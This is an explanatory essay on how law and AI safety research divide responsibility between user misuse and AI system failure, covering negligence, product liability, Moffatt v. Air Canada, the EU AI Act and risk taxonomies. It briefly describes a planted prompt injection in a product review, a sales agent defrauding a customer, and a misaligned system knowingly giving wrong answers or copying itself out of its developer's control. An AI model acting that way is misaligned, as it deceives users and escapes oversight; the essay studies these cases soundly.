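# Misuse by a user and failure by an AI system: how the line is drawn and why it matters for accountability

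## Who can be held accountable when an AI system is involved in harm

Harm involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually follows from several human decisions. One company built the system, often another put it into a service, and somebody gave it a task. When a person is injured, lawyers, investigators and the public tend to describe the cause as either misuse by a user or failure by the system. Misuse means that the user took the system outside the purpose or conditions its developer had set, through malice, carelessness or an honest mistake. Failure means that the system behaved in a way that its developer did not intend or that its user could not reasonably expect. The description that prevails affects much of what follows, including who pays and who has to change their conduct.

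In a hypothetical case, a hardware chain's website has a shopping assistant, a chatbot the chain bought from an AI company. A tenant asks it how to get black mould off her bathroom tiles. She follows its instructions to use bleach and an acidic descaler together, and the resulting chlorine gas puts her flatmate in hospital.

The AI company's lawyer argues that the tenant misused a shopping tool. In the lawyer's account, she clicked past terms of use that limit the assistant to choosing products and rule out safety advice. She told the assistant that ordinary cleaner had not worked and that she wanted something much stronger. Then she poured from two bottles whose labels both warn against mixing.

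The flatmate's lawyer argues that the system failed, and relies on different facts. The tenant asked a shop's own assistant an ordinary question about goods on the shop's shelves. The assistant recommended the mixture even though the catalogue it drew its answers from contained the text of both labels. This account doesn't contradict the other one.

### The parties

The AI company is the *developer*, the organisation that builds an AI system and puts it on the market. The term in European Union law is "provider", and the usual term for machines is "manufacturer". The hardware chain is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use in its own service or business. The tenant, who gave the system its task, is the *user*, and the flatmate is the victim.

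One person can hold several of these roles, and several people can share one. If the tenant had breathed the gas herself, she would have been both user and victim. There may be two developers, if the AI company built its assistant on a language model that another firm trained. There could also be an outside attacker. Suppose a stranger had planted hidden instructions in a product review, and the assistant read the review and followed them. That stranger would probably be the most blameworthy person involved and also the hardest to find, which would give the flatmate a reason to pursue the developer and the deployer instead. A negligence suit over AI can name developers, deployers and even end users without first identifying a single responsible actor, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication.

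*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) points out that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. An AI system therefore cannot be a defendant or owe anyone damages. The paper also holds that an AI system cannot deserve blame, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Philosophers have offered other grounds for that view, such as a lack of sentience or understanding.

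### Four meanings of "accountable"

People who agree on every fact of an accident can still misunderstand each other about who is accountable, because "accountable" may mean having caused the harm, deserving moral blame for it, owing compensation, or having to explain what happened and put it right. Porter and colleagues draw similar distinctions, building on a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They separate causal responsibility, the responsibilities that come with a role, legal liability, and moral responsibility.

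Something can easily count as a cause of harm. Under the NESS test, it only has to be a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The tenant's pouring, the assistant's answer and the chain's decision to put the assistant on its site all meet this test, which does not rank them.

A person can be blamed for harm only if they were a cause of it, had a practical chance to do otherwise (the control condition), and could have foreseen the consequences (the knowledge condition). It is fair to demand reasons from someone who meets all three conditions, but resentment or punishment is fair only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe each other.

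Compensation belongs to legal liability, which has its own conditions. Porter and colleagues have no single category for explaining and correcting. Explaining follows from moral responsibility, which makes it reasonable to ask for reasons. Correcting belongs to a role, so whoever has the job of keeping the assistant safe has to fix it, even if no court orders a payment.

Causing harm is necessary for blame and liability, but not sufficient for either. Still, England's National Health Service advises people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it as an accusation. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated and fear that it can get in the way of learning from accidents.

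Their worked example is a fictitious collision at sea. A remote operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship when the connection drops, just as the operator sees another vessel ahead. The ship switches to autonomous mode. Heavy rain and a crust of salt have degraded its camera images, its trained classifier cannot identify the obstacle in time, and several sailors on the other vessel die. The operator's failure to send a steering command helped to cause the deaths, but the lost connection made sending one impossible, so the operator is not to blame for that failure. The operator may be to blame for not raising an alarm, if that was possible. The owner should have kept the cameras clean. The shipbuilder decided that the collision-avoidance system was ready for use. The communications provider, the camera maker and the company behind the collision-avoidance software may each have breached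 a duty too.

A lawyer for the families might well focus on the cameras, because a dirty lens is much easier to prove than a fault in a trained classifier. Who pays can therefore depend on which failure leaves the clearest evidence, which may not be the worst failure.

### Negligence

Most claims for compensation after an accident fall under tort law, the rules for remedying harm that one party wrongfully does to another. Its most general tool is negligence, which asks whether somebody was careless. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) illustrates it with a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal crash. The claimant has to prove four things:

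- **Duty.** The motorist owed other people on the road reasonable care. Some defendants owe a stricter duty: a doctor must meet the standard that prevails in the profession.
- **Breach.** The motorist fell below that standard by looking at the phone.
- **Injury.** Somebody suffered harm of a kind the law recognises.
- **Causation.** The crash would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them was direct enough. Usually this second part limits liability to harm the defendant could reasonably have anticipated, the idea known as foreseeability.

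In the mould case, the flatmate could say that the tenant owed her a duty of care in their shared home and breached it by ignoring two labels. Her claim against the chain would depend on different conduct, such as whether anyone tested the assistant on cleaning questions before it went live. Employers can also be liable for their staff, so if a shop employee had passed on the assistant's advice at the counter, the chain could be liable for the employee's negligence as well as its own.

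The injury requirement leaves a gap that matters for AI, because courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. A human fraudster would be liable for deceit, but the agent is not a person and the developer deceived nobody. The customer also recovers nothing in negligence, because under existing doctrine the developer has no duty of care covering that kind of loss.

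### Strict product liability and the three kinds of defect

The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) defines products liability as the civil liability of a manufacturer or seller for injury that its product causes to a buyer or a third party. Under strict liability, which spread through American law from the 1960s, a maker can be liable however careful it was. The claimant must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time, and that the defect caused the injury. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, traces strict liability to mass production, which left buyers unable to inspect how factories made their goods and gave injured people little hope of finding out what had gone wrong inside. Sellers can also insure against such losses more easily than their customers can.

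A *defect* is a flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous, and American law recognises flaws in manufacture, design and warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's design, no matter how careful the maker was. The textbook example is a soda bottle that explodes when thousands of others from the same plant do not.

A design defect is present in every copy of a product. A table saw without a blade guard has a design defect if a guard was a reasonable alternative and would have prevented foreseeable injuries. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) describes the two tests courts use for design defects. They either weigh the design's risks against its benefits and look for a safer alternative, or judge the product by the safety consumers expect. A product has a warning defect if its instructions omit or inadequately explain a danger the maker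 knew of or should have foreseen, as when a drain cleaner's label doesn't say that it reacts with bleach.

The flatmate's best argument is probably about design. If the developer could have added a step that compared each suggested combination with the label texts, leaving it out looks like leaving off the blade guard. She could also argue that a line in the terms of use is a poor warning when the assistant could have shown a warning beside the answer.

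Before strict product liability can apply to an AI assistant, a court has to accept that the assistant is a product. Many American courts have treated software as a service or as the expression of ideas and declined to apply strict liability to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). In the leading case on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which arose from a chatbot's conversations with an underage user, a federal district court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, such as its alleged lack of age verification, but dismissed the parts of the claims that rested on what the chatbot had expressed. It also let claims proceed against Google as a component maker, because Google's language model allegedly powered the chatbot. The ruling came before any finding on the merits, and the parties have since agreed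 to settle. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is still the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States.

### Comparative fault

Under the rule of comparative fault, courts can divide damages among several parties according to each party's percentage of fault. The Justice Speakers Institute applies this rule to AI, saying that a developer that fails to warn, a deployer that fails to supervise and a user who relies on the system unreasonably can each bear a portion of the damages.

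Suppose a court values the flatmate's injuries at $100,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the AI company for the missing check, 30% to the chain for skipping its own tests and 20% to the tenant for ignoring the labels. The company then owes $50,000, the chain $30,000 and the tenant $20,000. Under this approach both lawyers can be partly right, and they argue about how much misuse and how much failure there was, rather than which of the two it was.

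### The default for ordinary machines, and why AI strains it

For ordinary machines, the law divides liability fairly clearly between users and manufacturers. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* describes the default rule, under which courts hold careless users liable for negligence and manufacturers liable for defects. If a car crashes, the manufacturer is liable if the steering wheel jammed during normal driving, and the driver is liable if he or she was speeding recklessly. An investigator can usually identify the cause by examining the steering and reconstructing the car's speed.

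An AI system's behaviour is harder to classify because no programmer specified it directly. In conventional software, as Ramakrishnan explains, programmers specify by hand how inputs lead to outputs. A modern AI model is a vast array of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to fit patterns in data. No engineer at the AI company wrote code telling the system to recommend combining bleach with descaler, so there is no line of code to delete.

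The concept of a manufacturing defect is hard to apply to AI because it needs a design to compare the product with. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, contrasts AI with an airbag. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate on particular physical triggers, so a passenger may be injured even though the airbag worked as intended. Developers tend to state an AI safeguard as a goal, such as "filter harmful content". Any harmful answer that gets past the safeguard then departs from the intended design, and the developer is strictly liable however careful it was. Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax on safety measures, and would ask instead whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers expect after an adequate warning. Ramakrishnan doubts that such flaws count as manufacturing defects at all. The two are joint reporters, or lead drafters,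 of the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to set out common-law principles for AI, and they have not agreed on how to classify harmful answers.

The difficulty with negligence, Selbst argues, is that people buy AI tools to find patterns they could not see themselves, so they are badly placed to notice when a tool is wrong. A doctor who follows a mistaken recommendation may have done nothing careless, in which case the patient has no negligence claim against her. Selbst still opposes moving all such cases to products liability, because professionals could then shed their duty of care by "buying a fancier computer". Ramakrishnan is less worried about opacity, because courts already judge a car maker by its policies, release decisions and accident rates, and judge human error without neuroscience. This reasoning works well for claims against developers,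 who have policies and test records to examine, but it helps less with a claim against the doctor, where a court can examine only the recommendation and her own judgement.

The other strain comes from the range of things one system can do. A steering wheel has one use, and older AI systems were also narrow. A model that diagnosed disease could not drive a car. A general-purpose model can tutor, write software and advise on mould, so its intended purpose (the use its developer states in instructions, marketing and technical documents) rules out far fewer uses. The same ability is often both useful and dangerous. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely because the model taught well, as a rule of strict liability for all misuse would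 require.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published a legal statement on AI harms under the law of England and Wales. The taskforce concluded that existing law can resolve most such disputes, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that, in the taskforce's view, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms, and a business cannot escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it. An English flatmate would therefore have good reason to start with the hardware chain.

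## What counts as misuse and what counts as failure

In the mould case, the AI company's lawyer asks whether the tenant kept to the purpose and conditions set for the assistant. The flatmate's lawyer asks a different question, whether the assistant behaved as it should. Even an honest mistake can be misuse, so calling something misuse does not by itself blame anyone.

The definition of failure needs to include both the developer's intention and the user's reasonable expectation. If it included only the developer's intention, a system whose developer intended very little would hardly ever count as failing. If it included only the user's expectation, a shop assistant that had misquoted prices for months would no longer count as failing once its regular customers came to expect wrong prices.

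Since neither answer settles the other, there are four combinations:

| | The system behaved as it should | The system did not behave as it should |
|---|---|---|
| **Use within the intended purpose** | *Neither:* companies adopt a translation system that works well, and translators lose their jobs | *Failure only:* an airline's chatbot tells a customer about a refund rule that the airline does not have |
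| **Use outside the intended purpose** | *Misuse only:* a fraudster has a language model write convincing letters from a bank | *Both:* a chatbot fulfils a forbidden request that its safeguard should have refused |

A fraudster might ask a model for a polite notice telling customers to verify their accounts again. A real bank could make the same request. The model writes a good letter, as its developer intended, and the fraud comes from how the fraudster uses it.

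*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns advice from a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for more than C$1,600 and applied within a week, but the airline refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

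Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, in effect accusing Moffatt of relying on the chatbot too much. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. It also rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, calling this a "remarkable submission". The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares.

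Air Canada did not tell the Civil Resolution Tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision does not establish that the chatbot invented a rule, as language models sometimes do. People often cite the case as an example of this, but the chatbot may have recited outdated text that someone at the airline had written. If so, it worked as programmed, and it counts as a failure only because a customer could reasonably expect a correct answer. The tribunal did not have to choose between these explanations. It asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and found that it had not.

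If no user misused the AI system and the system did not fail, an injured person has little basis for a claim in court. The translators cannot point to a careless user or a faulty system.

### When the system is meant to refuse

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests and add filters that block certain answers, so refusing is part of the intended behaviour. If a user asks for something forbidden and gets it, the user has misused the system and the system has also failed. A kitchen knife, by contrast, cannot refuse a task, so its maker can still say after a stabbing that the product worked. A developer that responds to a complaint by saying that the user broke the rules may be correct, but it has not addressed whether the system failed.

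Under this reasoning, not every misuse is a failure. The fraudster's request contained nothing a safeguard could detect. The letter would count as a failure only if the developer had meant its safeguards to stop all fraud, and Geistfeld has goals that broad in mind when he warns of a perfection tax on safety measures.

Judging a system by its developer's intentions also gives developers an incentive to leave out safeguards. A developer with no safeguards intends no refusals, so its system works as intended when somebody misuses it. Adding a filter gives the system a new way to fail. Judging by the user's expectations doesn't solve this problem, because a malicious user expects the harmful answer and gets it, and the victim may never have used the system. A legal standard based on the safeguards the developer should have had can solve it.

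### The definitions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, starts from how a system's developer, or provider, describes it. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for that intention is what the provider says in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

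To apply this to the mould case, a lawyer would first have to identify the provider, which is probably the AI company but could be the hardware chain if the chain commissioned the assistant and put it into service under its own name. The lawyer would then read everything the provider had published about the assistant. Terms of use that exclude safety advice would be relevant, but so would a sales brochure that shows the assistant explaining how to clean a bathroom, and the two would contradict each other.

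Point 13 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that is not in accordance with the system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Under the words "may result", the misuse need not be likely. Motive isn't part of the definition, so it can cover predictable fraud as well as predictable slips. Because the definition includes interaction with other systems, it also covers cases with no human misuser, such as another company's AI agent sending the shopping assistant requests it was never built to handle.

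The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stress that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Providers should still plan for it, much as American product law expects manufacturers to plan for some foreseeable misuse of their machines.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act does not define failure. The closest term it defines is "performance", a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider's documents specify that purpose, so they are the standard for judging both the user's conduct and the system's performance.

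Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to take measures against them. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, but a shopping assistant is not one of them.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. One reason for the delay, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains in a briefing updated in October 2026, was that the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines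 for the technical standards that providers need. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally fall under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Compensation for victims is a separate matter, which the EU regulates through its Product Liability Directive.)

Since 2 December 2026, a narrower rule in the Omnibus has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks this rule if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical modification, and the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must also correct misuse that it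 observes or that others report.

For a deployer, the test is instead whether it used the system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that bypasses an image generator's strong safeguards to do so could therefore be in breach even if the provider is not. The provider of a generator without safeguards could be in breach before anyone misuses it. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act, so other laws have to cover them.

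### Whose purpose is it when a model can do almost anything?

These definitions work well for a system with one purpose. If the provider of an exam-scoring system documents that it is for scoring mathematics papers, a school that uses it on essays has misused it. The definitions are harder to apply to a general-purpose AI system. The EU AI Act defines such a system by its capability to serve a variety of purposes, so it is unclear which uses would fall outside its purpose.

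The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out a reading on which the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose by choosing its specific use. A user who chooses a high-risk use may then take on the obligations of a provider. This makes some practical sense, since a company that sells a general chatbot cannot know that a particular customer will use it to rank job applicants. But it fits badly with Article 3, which refers to the use intended by the provider. It would also make misuse nearly impossible, because almost any use would match the purpose the user had set.

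The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies especially when the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

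On this approach, a provider can't advertise an assistant for every office task and then call it misuse when a customer uses it to screen applicants. But point 13 applies foreseeability to uses outside the intended purpose, while the draft guidelines treat it as one reason to count a use as intended, and these two roles are hard to keep apart. Whether ranking applicants with a general chatbot is foreseeable misuse or intended use would depend mostly on how clearly and consistently the provider had ruled it out. The draft deals only with classification as high-risk and is not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

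A system's purpose also affects who counts as its provider. Suppose a recruitment agency adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants. If the chatbot's purpose did not previously include high-risk uses, the agency has changed that purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the original developer then ceases to be the provider of that system. The developer must still help the agency, for instance by telling it about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless the developer had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If the developer's marketing had already included high-risk uses like this in the chatbot's purpose, the agency has not changed the purpose, and the developer keeps the provider's duties.

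### Malicious use, careless use, over-reliance and honest mistake

Conduct that counts as misuse can deserve very different amounts of blame. Four tenants could put a flatmate in hospital with the same two bottles:

- One wants to hurt the flatmate, and mentions mould only to get past the assistant's refusals. This is malicious use.
- Another reads both warnings and mixes the products anyway because she is in a hurry. This is careless use.
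- A third has had good advice from the assistant for months and has stopped reading labels. This is over-reliance.
- The last has bottles whose labels have come off. She reasonably assumes that a shop's own assistant is there to give cleaning advice, and has no idea that its terms exclude it. This is an honest mistake.

Different measures would have stopped each tenant. A warning beside the answer would probably have helped the tenant with the missing labels, and might have helped the one who had stopped reading them. The tenant in a hurry had already ignored two warnings. A warning would not have stopped the tenant who wanted to cause harm, so the system needed to refuse that request.

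Over-reliance is the hardest of these to classify, because the task may be within the intended purpose and the user breaches only a condition of use, the instruction to keep checking. In research on automation, however, over-reliance is the main meaning of "misuse". Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper shaped the field's vocabulary, distinguish use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation.

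False alarms commonly lead to disuse. Suppose that a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of the flights without one. Pilots will then hear about 100 false alarms for each real one. They will soon learn to ignore the alarm, even though its designers may think of 1% as a low error rate. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the fault is.

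The fourth term, *abuse*, differs most from everyday usage because it refers to something designers and managers do. They abuse automation when they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. This can encourage both misuse and disuse. An operator's over-reliance may therefore be partly the fault of the people who designed the job, or partly the result of a display that made it hard to see what the automation was doing.

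Over-reliance can also combine with failure. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. By the table above, this is a failure, and it is also misuse if the system's instructions included checking the ship's position by other means. Lee and See treat this kind of misuse as inadvertent, so they don't use the word as an accusation.

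### How AI safety researchers divide the risks

Researchers who study AI risks draw their own version of the distinction to work out how to prevent harm, whereas courts are mostly concerned with who should be held responsible for it.

By 2019, many people writing about AI risks divided them into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe misuse risks as those in which people use AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious. Accident risks are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept both categories but argue that the two cover only the last step before the harm, so they add a third category, structural risk. A technology creates structural risk when it changes people's circumstances and incentives in ways that lead to harm.

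Their historical example is the railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped to start and widen the war. The trains ran as planned and nobody misused them. AI could similarly put pressure on a country to strike first in a crisis by making that country's nuclear forces easier to find. A useful test is whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If not, the cause is structural.

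Zwetsloot and Dafoe also think that structure explains some harms that look like ordinary accidents. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They worried that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Since the developer had decided that the car should not brake, a definition of failure based only on the developer's intention would imply that the car worked.

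Google DeepMind's researchers use four categories. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, are concerned with severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that matches the most skilled 1% of adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The categories themselves apply to AI in general:

| Category | What happens | Example |
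|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The system gives convincing answers that it knows to be wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance |
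| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | No single party is at fault |

"Knowingly" here is broad enough to include a model following, as if by instinct, a bias it learned in training, so it does not require anything like human awareness.

Both misalignment and mistakes would count as failure in the four-cell table. Shah and colleagues separate them because the remedies differ. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, works well against mistakes. Misalignment, in which a system acts against its developer's wishes, calls for precautions like those a company takes against an untrustworthy employee, including monitoring and limits on access.

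The scheme fits accountability less well. It treats misuse as always intentional and mistakes as always the system's, so it has no category for the tenant who misread a situation or was in a hurry, although people like her probably appear in many ordinary disputes. Shah and colleagues do not present the four areas as a complete classification, and they say the areas overlap. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's control, which is both misuse and misalignment.

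Reducing an AI system's failures may also make it more useful to a criminal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that an AGI that reliably does what people want would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because some people will want terrible things. They think that many current techniques for making systems follow human goals plausibly increase this risk, although they see no reason in principle why every such technique must.

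### The objection that both words hide recklessness

The AI researcher David Krueger criticized the division of AI existential risk into accidents and misuse in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), posted on the online forum LessWrong in January 2023. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. He argued that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who caused the disaster on purpose. Hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, but Krueger thinks many people would accept some risk of it in exchange for a large personal benefit. He expects most of the danger to come from this recklessness and from competition that rewards it, and neither word describes this well.

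Steven Byrnes, another researcher, replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. A driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident, and nobody would excuse him. The official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had the word "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted to distinguish between an AI system doing what its designers specifically intended and one doing what they never wanted. But he agreed that dividing existential risk into accident and misuse works poorly. If two countries fought a war with AI systems and humanity died in the crossfire, he would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse, and the systems might have done what their designers wanted.

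Rob Bensinger defended the pair more firmly, drawing the line by whether the developers intended the bad outcome. He counted mixed cases as accidents because, if someone tries to become a dictator with an AI system he cannot control, his plans make no difference to what happens. That is reasonable for predicting or preventing a disaster, but it leaves out too much for accountability, because the would-be dictator's plans are a large part of what he should answer for. Taken literally, Bensinger's line would also make an ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot an accident, since the chatbot's developers never intended it. But he was thinking of developers who run their own very powerful systems and so are also the users.

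Bensinger was also sceptical of replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. Rohin Shah, who was later lead author on the DeepMind paper, made a related point about "structural". People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger, who prefers "structural" to "accident", conceded that this was a good point. His preferred term may therefore do more to excuse developers.

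His objection is strongest where he asks whether "intend" means that the developers sought the outcome or only that they knew it would probably follow from what they did. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote. Suppose a company tests a chatbot, finds that one forbidden request in fifty gets through, and releases it anyway. A user who then obtains a harmful answer has misused the system, and the system has also failed, because the company did not want that answer to get through. But calling the incident misuse or failure leaves out the fact that the company knew the odds. Criminal law makes finer distinctions, between aiming at a harm, knowing that it is practically certain to follow, knowingly risking it, missing a danger that a careful person would have noticed, and having no way to foresee it.

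## Foreseeability: what had to be foreseen, by whom and in what detail

Negligence claims depend on foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind. They rarely require proof that anybody wanted the harm or knew it was coming. Early English law had no such test, and wrongdoers paid for the direct consequences of their acts whether or not anyone could have predicted them. By the late nineteenth century, as Abungu recounts in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), American courts had made foreseeability central to negligence, reasoning that people cannot take precautions against a risk they have no way of knowing about.

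A defendant's lack of foresight is no excuse. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English case that Rane (2024) retells in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the neighbour's property burned. The man pleaded that he was not intelligent enough to have seen the danger, but the court held him liable because a reasonable person would have seen it. Likewise, an AI developer would not be excused because its staff never thought of a danger that a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

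### Duty, breach and proximate cause

One of Abungu's hypothetical cases involves an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision. It controls a house's thermostats and kitchen appliances. While the resident is asleep, the agent turns on the electric stove. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. If the resident sues the developer in the United States, foreseeability can come up at three points:

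| Element of negligence | Question about foreseeability | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Could the developer's conduct foreseeably endanger people like the resident? | The judge |
| Breach | How likely and how serious was the foreseeable harm, and what would it have cost to prevent? | The jury |
| Proximate cause | Was the fire the same general kind of harm as the risk the developer had carelessly created? | The jury |

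The right-hand column matters because a judge who finds no duty can end the case before a jury hears any evidence. Partly for this reason, Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question, but most states have kept it. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi surveyed state courts in 2011 and found that most of them looked at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk in deciding duty, even though a duty is supposed to be a general rule.

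Foreseeability at the breach stage is about the danger the conduct created, not the injury that followed. Cardi imagines two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The damages differ, but the drivers were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

A claim can fail for lack of proximate cause if the actual injury was of an unforeseeable type, if the chain of events was too unexpected, or if the victim was outside the foreseeable zone of risk. Courts can interpret foreseeability broadly. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

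Judges have argued for a century about which of these elements foreseeability belongs to, and *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) is the classic statement of both positions. A railway guard accidentally caused a package to fall. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty of care because that duty extended only to people within the foreseeable zone of danger, and she was outside it. William Andrews dissented. He thought that everyone owes a duty of care to people in general, and that foreseeability is one factor in deciding how far liability should reach. He thought a jury should decide that question, taking fairness and policy into account.

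Suppose the chlorine gas in the mould case had drifted up a ventilation shaft and injured a neighbour. Under Cardozo's approach, a judge would first ask whether the AI company owed any duty to people in other flats, and could dismiss the claim if it owed none. Andrews would have let the neighbour put her case to a jury, though she might still have lost.

### How much precaution a foreseeable risk requires

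A risk can be foreseeable and still not worth preventing. A driver on a main road knows that somebody may ignore the stop sign on a side road. She should watch the side road, as Kowert explains in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2017), but she doesn't have to slow down at every junction. If she sees a car coming too fast to stop, a crash is much more likely and she has to brake.

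Judge Learned Hand turned this reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is a breach if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $2 million a year, and without it the developer's system would cause a $10 million harm every two years on average. The expected harm, PL, is then 0.5 × $10 million, or $5 million a year. This exceeds the cost of the safeguard, so omitting it is a breach. If the harm occurred only once every ten years on average, PL would be $1 million a year, and the developer could reasonably omit the safeguard. PL equals the cost of the safeguard when the harm occurs once every five years.

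This assumes the safeguard always works. If it stopped only 30% of the harms, it would save $1.5 million a year, and $2 million would be too much to pay for it.

P and L are supposed to be what a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. Kowert expects jurors to find this difficult with software. After an accident, an expert can almost always describe a change that would have prevented it. The burden then seems to be no more than typing a few lines of code, although with a trained model there may be no such lines.

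Kowert also doubts that developers will succeed by arguing that their systems do more good than harm overall. The oral polio vaccine did more good than harm too, but in 2007 a Missouri appeals court upheld an $8.5 million verdict for a person who had caught polio from it.

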